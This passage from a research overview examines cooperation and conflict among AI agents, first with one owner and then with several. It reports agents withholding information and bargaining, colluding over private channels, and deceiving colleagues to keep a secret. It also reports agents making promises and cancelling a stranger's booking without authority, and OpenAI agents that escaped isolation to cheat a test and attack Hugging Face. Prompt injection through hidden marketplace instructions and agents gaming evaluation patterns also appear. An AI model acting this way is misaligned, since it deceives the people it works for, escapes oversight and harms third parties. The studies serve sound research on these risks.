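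Other models didn't follow their private payoffs so closely. In the same experiment, Claude Fable 5 paid for information in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both correctly identified the action with the higher payoff every time, so they understood the payoffs. In some of their written reasoning, they acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. Yet Fable rarely helped in the full game, where it had to carry out every step itself, so it could look self-sacrificing in one experiment and selfish in the other.

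Malenfant's work therefore shows that assigned payoffs can divide a team, at least with some models, but not that the models already had conflicting interests. An owner could assign such payoffs by accident, as in the fact-checking dilemma.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a setting where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of the same model work on tasks in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each finished task earns $10,000 and requires four pieces of information, which other agents may hold. A public directory lists who has what. Messages are free, and an agent that sends a piece of information keeps its own copy.

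An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so it neither gains nor loses by answering another agent's request. But the prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue. Agents that ask for what they need, send what others request and submit finished work immediately complete about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, completed 161, and OpenAI's o3 completed 34.

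To separate ability from willingness, Yadav and colleagues automated part of the work. In one version, software made all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks. In another, software answered all the requests, so the agents only had to make them and submit finished tasks. The table gives results as a percentage of the 204 tasks. The last column gives the share of the agents' private reasoning that contained phrases about withholding information, bargaining or putting their own tasks first.

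| Model | All work done by agents | Software asks | Software answers | Reasoning about withholding or bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
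| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the software asked for information and badly when it had to do the asking itself, so its main problem was a lack of ability. The results for o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini were the opposite. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models could do the work but withheld information from their teammates.

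The case is strongest for o3. Although nobody had mentioned a market, it described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip" and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. Even this evidence is limited, because the researchers searched for set phrases, including the single word "leverage", which can be used innocently. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may justify a choice it made for other reasons.

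Unwillingness to share information is a poor explanation for o3-mini's results. The model completed about 103 tasks when it did everything itself but only 35 when the software made the requests for it, although it then had less to do. Its reasoning almost never mentioned withholding information. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, compared with 95% when it did everything itself. A selfish agent would have submitted the rest too, because they would have added to its own revenue. The automatic requests may have given it too many messages to deal with.

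The same doubt applies in part to o3, which submitted fewer than half of its completed tasks when it had to answer requests itself, but all of them when the software answered. It probably both bargained without reason and neglected work that would have benefited everyone, including itself.

The payoffs can't explain the bargaining, since withholding earned nothing and went against the instructions. The remaining explanations are error or something the model picked up in training, such as a habit of treating any exchange between separate parties as a trade. Such a habit could do as much damage as a selfish goal, but the experiment can't show which of the two o3 had. It also doesn't show that more capable models generally cooperate less. The more capable o3 cooperated less than o3-mini, but across all eight models capability had no clear relation to performance.

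### What changes when the instructions change

Yadav and colleagues also tried telling the agents to follow the three steps: request what you need, send what others ask for, and submit tasks when they are ready. GPT-5 mini rose from 39% of the possible tasks to 77%, and o3 from 17% to 31%. In a separate test, they paid agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The payments worked better than the instructions for o3, which reached 49%, but less well for GPT-5 mini, which reached 67%. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already cooperating.

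GPT-5 mini's improvement casts doubt on the idea that it was unwilling to help. The new instructions explained more clearly what cooperating meant but added no reward for it. An agent that benefited from withholding information would have had less reason to change. For example, a hotel's agent told to answer every question promptly would still have reason to hide the hotel's lowest price.

The bonus is harder to interpret. It existed only as a number in a simulation, and o3 had nothing to spend it on. It may have worked as an incentive, as it would for the miner, or as a hint that the developers really wanted agents to share. The travel company might not care which, as long as the searcher does its job. But even if a bonus works, that doesn't prove the agent had a conflicting goal before.

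The prompt may also have encouraged rivalry, because it included a board showing each agent's revenue. When the researchers hid the board, public system messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts, GPT-5 mini completed 49% more tasks and o3 22% more, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer. They removed all three at once, so the board's own effect is unclear.

Malenfant tested more elaborate changes, including GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its earlier attempts and their scores, then rewrites its own instructions. With GEPA, Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped paying for information. The best-looking option was always the unsafe one, and the agents had learned to pick the next best. When Malenfant broke this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the worst-looking option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. A developer who saw only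 the 100% success rate would have thought that the agents had learned to help each other.

In Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, agents practise on sets of cases that look identical but hide different unsafe options, so no visible pattern solves them all. CREDIT rewards an agent for paying for information only if that information leads to a better result in every case in the set. With the resulting instructions, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 always paid, passed on a warning and succeeded, wherever the unsafe option was. The small model OLMo 7B already paid 77% of the time without the instructions, and 99% with them. Its team's success rate in standard games rose from 1% to 42%, but went no higher because information still got lost or went unused.

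These instructions didn't change the game's payoffs, but an owner can change those too. In the experiment with different shares, a slightly larger share of the team reward was enough to make Sol and Nemotron help almost every time.

### When agents side with each other

Besides helping each other too little, agents can help each other at the team's expense. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of collusion in simulated teams that schedule hospital patients, divide up software work or arrange meetings. All the agents are supposed to maximise one joint score.

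The researchers gave two agents in each team a private channel and compared the team's results with and without it. They measured whether the pair's choices benefited them relative to the other agents, and had a language model rate how collusive their messages looked. Both measures matter because agents can plan to collude and then choose ordinary actions, or favour each other without discussing it openly.

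When the prompt told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, 15 of 19 models gained an advantage over the rest of the team. The experimenters assigned this conflict too. Without that instruction, the private channel reliably made the conversations look more collusive, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5, but the pair's actions gave them no reliable advantage on average across the models. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, gained an advantage in a larger follow-up, but the researchers had picked it because its earlier result was high.

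Even the talk that seems suspicious may be harmless. In one private exchange, an agent only suggested that the two take different tasks to avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they infer collusion from behaviour rather than intent, and that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another place to talk. They found that monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion. A team's owner can do either without knowing why the agents collude.

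In a much more serious, real incident in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart during a security test found a way to communicate and worked together to cheat on the test. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

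These agents had one owner and often cooperated well, but they worked against what that owner wanted. The test's rules clearly allowed only one way of solving each task, and agents recognised that the attack broke them and was unethical. Many had been given tasks that could not be solved as intended, which gave them a reason to look for ways to cheat. Training may also have contributed, since an OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it does not show how much of the cooperation came from a goal the agents acquired there.

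## What changes when an agent with another owner joins

Suppose the travel company replaces its own searcher with an agent from a hotel-search firm. The planner still sends the same requests and gets back the same kind of list. But the new searcher works for the search firm, which earns a commission from some of the hotels it recommends.

### Six assumptions that fail

| Question | The company's own searcher | The search firm's searcher |
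|---|---|---|
| Who may give it orders? | The planner, on the company's behalf | Only the search firm; the planner can make requests |
| Are its reports honest? | Usually, and the company can change its scoring or instructions if not | Perhaps not, if the firm gains by favouring certain hotels |
| What can the planner tell it? | Anything that helps the search | Only what the firm can't use against the customer |
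| Who decides that the task is done? | The planner or the checker | Each firm may have its own view |
| Who keeps the record? | The company, which has the whole log | Each firm, for its own part |
| Who settles a disagreement? | The company's managers | Nobody, unless the firms have agreed on someone |

How much context an agent can safely share depends on how honestly the other agent will use it. The planner used to pass on the whole request, including the fact that the customer would pay up to €180 a night. If the search firm earns a percentage of the price, its agent has a reason to return rooms at €175. The planner can withhold the limit, but then some of the rooms returned will exceed it and the search will take more rounds.

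Qian and colleagues consider the lack of a final decision-maker one of the main ways multi-principal systems differ from single-principal ones. Inside a company, someone can always end a dispute by giving an order. Separate principals need to reach an agreement, follow a policy they settled in advance, or go to an arbiter they both accept. Each also needs a way to check afterwards who did what and on what information, because neither has automatic access to the other's logs.

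As in ordinary outsourcing, the two firms can sign a contract that sets the fee, defines what counts as a finished search, lets the travel company inspect records and names a court to settle disputes. Such a contract restores several of the assumptions, but it works less well when a planner finds an unfamiliar agent online and needs an answer within seconds.

### Two bids for one job

Suppose the planner can choose between two agents for a search. Agent 1 would spend €4 on computing time to do it, and agent 2 would spend €6. The planner asks each agent for its cost and picks the cheaper one, much as a manager in Contract Net picks a contractor, except that here the choice is based on price.

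If the travel company owns both agents, neither gains by exaggerating. Agent 1 reports €4 and agent 2 reports €6, so agent 1 gets the job and the company spends €4.

Now suppose the agents have separate owners, and the winner receives whatever it bid. Agent 1 would earn nothing by bidding its cost of €4. If it knows agent 2's cost, it can bid €5.99 and earn €1.99, because agent 2 can't undercut it without making a loss. The job still goes to the agent with the lower cost, but its bid no longer shows what the work costs.

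If the agents don't know each other's costs, they have to guess. Agent 1 might bid €7 because it expects agent 2's cost to be €8. If agent 2 then bids €6.50, it wins, and the work uses €6 of computing time when agent 1 could have done it for €4.

A different payment rule removes the guesswork. The lowest bidder still wins, but receives the second-lowest bid instead of its own. Agent 1 then gets €6 for any bid below €6 and earns €2. Bidding below €4 wouldn't raise its payment, and if it bid above €6 it would lose the job. Agent 2 could win only by bidding below €4, and would then receive €4 for work that costs it €6.

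An agent's bid determines only whether it wins, because the other agent's bid sets the price. An agent that bids its true cost wins when the price would cover that cost and loses when it wouldn't, so no other bid can do better. Economists call this a second-price or Vickrey auction. The Clarke tax on group decisions uses a similar idea.

The travel company pays €6 under this rule, about the same as when agent 1 knew its rival's cost and bid just below it. The rule's advantage is that the job goes to the cheaper agent even when costs are private.

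The rule has weaknesses too. If the owners collude, agent 2 can bid €10 and take a share of agent 1's larger payment, although the company could limit this by setting a maximum price. The company could also invent a third bid of €4.50 to pay less, so the bidders have to trust whoever runs the auction. And a winner that bid honestly could still check two hotels and report that it checked ten.

### What A2A supplies

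To hold such an auction, the planner has to find the agents and exchange messages with them. A2A handles this part. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the planner would deal with the outside searcher as follows:

1. The search firm publishes an agent card, a file that describes the searcher's skills and gives its address and login requirements.
2. The planner reads the card, obtains login details separately and sends a request.
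3. The searcher either replies at once or opens a task with its own identification number. It can then report that it is working, or that it needs more information or permission.
4. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the searcher attaches any results.

This procedure gives the outside agent a good deal of control. It can reject a task, and the planner's request to cancel one may fail. Once the searcher marks a task completed, the planner can't send further messages to that task and must open a new one to complain about the results. Ghumare points out that payment belongs to a separate protocol, so this procedure doesn't determine whether the travel company owes a fee.

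A2A also helps the planner check an agent's identity. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that requests go to the attacker. A digital signature, which is optional in A2A, lets the planner detect the change. But Ghumare stresses that a valid signature doesn't show whether its owner deserves trust. The search firm may have a genuine card and still return biased hotel rankings.

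Permission is harder to standardise. Suppose the searcher finds a room that requires a €150 deposit. It can pause the task and ask for approval, and the planner can ask the customer. But *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, which develops identity tools for agents, notes that the current A2A draft doesn't specify what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The draft forbids an agent to assume that permission for one step covers later messages about the same task, but the firms or an add-on standard have to settle the details.

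As for records, the specification recommends that agents keep an audit trail for sensitive operations, but doesn't require the two firms to share one.

### How MPAC handles several principals

MPAC, the standard that Qian and colleagues proposed in April 2026, deals more directly with disagreements. It is for agents that want to change something they share, such as a travel plan or a program's code. A piece of software called the coordinator keeps the official order of events:

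1. Each agent identifies itself and asks for a role. The coordinator grants only roles that the session's rules allow, so an agent can't appoint itself arbiter.
2. The agent announces what it plans to do and which parts of the shared work this would affect.
3. The coordinator looks for overlapping plans and reports any conflict to the agents involved.
4. Those agents accept or dispute each other's plans, and can refer a dispute to an arbiter. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator blocks changes to the disputed part.
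5. An agent that makes a change records which version it started from. The coordinator rejects the change if another agent has updated that version in the meantime.

For work between organisations, Qian and colleagues recommend a stricter mode in which agents wait for the coordinator's permission before they change anything. A person must always be able to overrule the agents in designated kinds of conflict.

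In one demonstration, three Claude agents planned a five-day trip for a father, a mother and their child. The father's agent claimed the second and third days for camping, but the mother's agent requested a $220 hotel room on the second. The coordinator reported the overlap and the agents exchanged reasons, including the child's wish for one fancy night after camping the year before. They settled on the hotel for the second day and camping for the third, then saved the whole plan at once so that nobody could act on only part of it.

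Qian and colleagues also timed three agents reviewing a change to a program. The job took 131.76 seconds when the agents worked one after another with a person passing on questions, and 27.38 seconds with MPAC. Time lost to waiting and rework fell from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds, while the time the models spent on decisions changed little. This was a single run, and some of the saving isn't specific to MPAC, because any system that let the agents work at the same time would have reduced the waiting.

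Another 66 tests checked whether the rules could be evaded, for example by sending changes to a blocked part of the work. These tests are useful, but they don't check whether agents describe their plans honestly. The father's agent could claim all five days for camping just to "give up" three of them later, and all its messages would be valid. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that MPAC only partly deals with participants who lie. They also assume that the coordinator itself is reliable, but if one participant runs it, the others may doubt that.

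### Why compatible messages do not make agents honest

Agents are interoperable if they can exchange messages and act on them. That is a technical property, whereas incentive compatibility depends on what each party gains. In the auction, both agents could send bids through A2A in the same format under either payment rule, but only the second-price rule makes honest bidding their best choice.

A better protocol can still make a payment rule easier to apply. The travel company can't fine the search firm for a false report unless it can show which agent sent the report and what the firms had agreed. Signed cards and MPAC's records help it show this. They could also support the contracts and reputation systems that CoopEval tested, since an agent can't have a reputation if nobody can recognise it the next time.

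Inside one company, interoperability is often enough for agents to cooperate, because the owner can give them the same goal. That may be why developers tend to talk about connecting agents and getting them to cooperate as the same problem.

### Customers and restaurants in a simulated market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* tested agents with different owners in markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music. It searches a directory, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. At the start, it doesn't know which restaurants can meet the request or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents don't know the customer's budget.

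The researchers measured each customer's gain as the value of a suitable order minus its price. They set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, a suitable meal was worth $40, so a customer who paid $18 for it gained $22. A customer who paid $18 for a meal at a restaurant without the live music lost $18.

When the software gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. Results were worse when agents had to write their own search queries. The stronger models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of what else the customer wanted.

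Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

This is probably partly because the agents rarely waited to compare offers. They chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. The researchers estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

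Businesses could also try to manipulate the customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and instructions hidden in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest business.

These were 2025 models with simulated customers, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's agents. The more lasting point is that when agents have different owners, other firms can profit from an agent's mistakes. The researchers blame the customers' losses on their agents' mistakes rather than on agents with goals of their own, and a planner inside the travel company could make the same mistakes. If it always takes its own searcher's first suggestion, it will sometimes miss a better hotel. But in a market, a restaurant that knows customers'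 agents take the first offer has more reason to speed up its replies than to improve its food or lower its prices. The experiment didn't test this reaction, because the businesses couldn't learn from earlier rounds.

### Four employees and one awkward schedule

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which four employees each leave it to a personal agent to decide who works on which of two projects. This is harder to talk about than a menu, which is mostly what the restaurants' agents had to describe.

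Two projects each need a data scientist, one to work with Bob, an engineer, and the other to work with Dan, a product manager. The two data scientists, Alice and Carol, are both better prepared for Bob's project, but each has told a colleague in confidence that she avoids Bob because of repeated harassment. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions not to reveal private matters. Dan's agent keeps asking anyone who turns down a project for the real reason.

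Alice's agent can therefore give a misleading reason, reveal her secret, refuse to explain, or accept Bob's project. It has no option that is honest, keeps her secret and reliably gets her what she wants.

The main experiment ran seven open-weight models ten times each, with 140 agents in total acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those misled the others, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Forty-one made false claims, for instance that Alice was well prepared for Dan's project, and 66 used true statements to hide the real reason. Twenty of the 41 had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false.

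Stronger instructions about confidentiality protected the secret but didn't make the agents more honest:

| Instruction about private matters | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled with true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Standard | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% |

In a further test, explicitly telling five of the models never to lie on Alice's behalf made little difference. Two models with unpublished weights made false claims less often, Claude Opus 5 in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20.

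But Taraz and colleagues also gave Alice's agent a ready-made excuse. A coworker asked for a meeting at four o'clock, the only time Bob was free. GPT-5.6 Sol used the meeting to avoid working with Bob in 8 of 10 runs. When the researchers removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually offered to move the meeting. This is good evidence that the conflict caused the excuse, because an agent that thought the meeting couldn't be moved would have treated it the same way both times.

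Some agents also made promises they had no authority to make. Across all nine models in the main setting, 31 of 180 agents offered the other data scientist a favour, such as help with a review, without asking the employee who would have to do the work.

Both projects got the people they needed in only 16 of 70 runs. Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario, designed it so that Alice and Carol couldn't both get what they wanted, and told the agents not to hand the decision to someone else. The result is therefore not an estimate of how often agents fail at ordinary scheduling. The manager had an agent too, but it mostly asked for explanations, and nothing forced a decision. A real manager could have assigned the projects. A traveller and a hotel can't count on that solution, because they have no common manager.

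### Proposals for systems with several owners

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a workshop in Paris about such systems. It brought together 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*. The resulting memo, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, concerns interactions between systems that different actors develop and operate. It proposes action in five areas:

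- **Identify:** give agents standard IDs and list models in registries, so that people can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave towards other systems, including whether they get into conflicts, collude or give in to hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, since people may react too slowly.
- **Report:** set up ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
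- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

An incident from August 2026, which Taraz and colleagues mention, shows why the first and last of these matter. A man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation without being asked to, and couldn't undo the cancellation. The member who lost the place would need to find out whose agent was responsible before claiming anything from its owner or developer.

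Liability is also the measure most like the auction's payment rule, because it changes what a firm gains. If the search firm had to compensate customers for false listings, it would have a reason to make its agent's reports accurate even when nobody checked them. Liability creates the threat of having to pay, and identification and monitoring make that threat believable.

Automatic containment again raises the question of authority. The travel company can shut down its own searcher at any time, but someone would have to decide who may stop the search firm's agent, on what evidence, and who pays if the alarm is false. The Foundation has planned a further seminar on who should carry out each of the five actions.

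Governments have started to address multi-agent systems as a separate subject. In August 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which discusses why governing them is different and includes governance tiers. But no binding rule appears to depend on whether a system's agents have one principal or several. MPAC makes that distinction explicitly, but it is a draft that Qian and colleagues aren't yet asking anyone to use in production. For now, the travel company and the search firm have to decide in their own contract whose records count and who settles a dispute.
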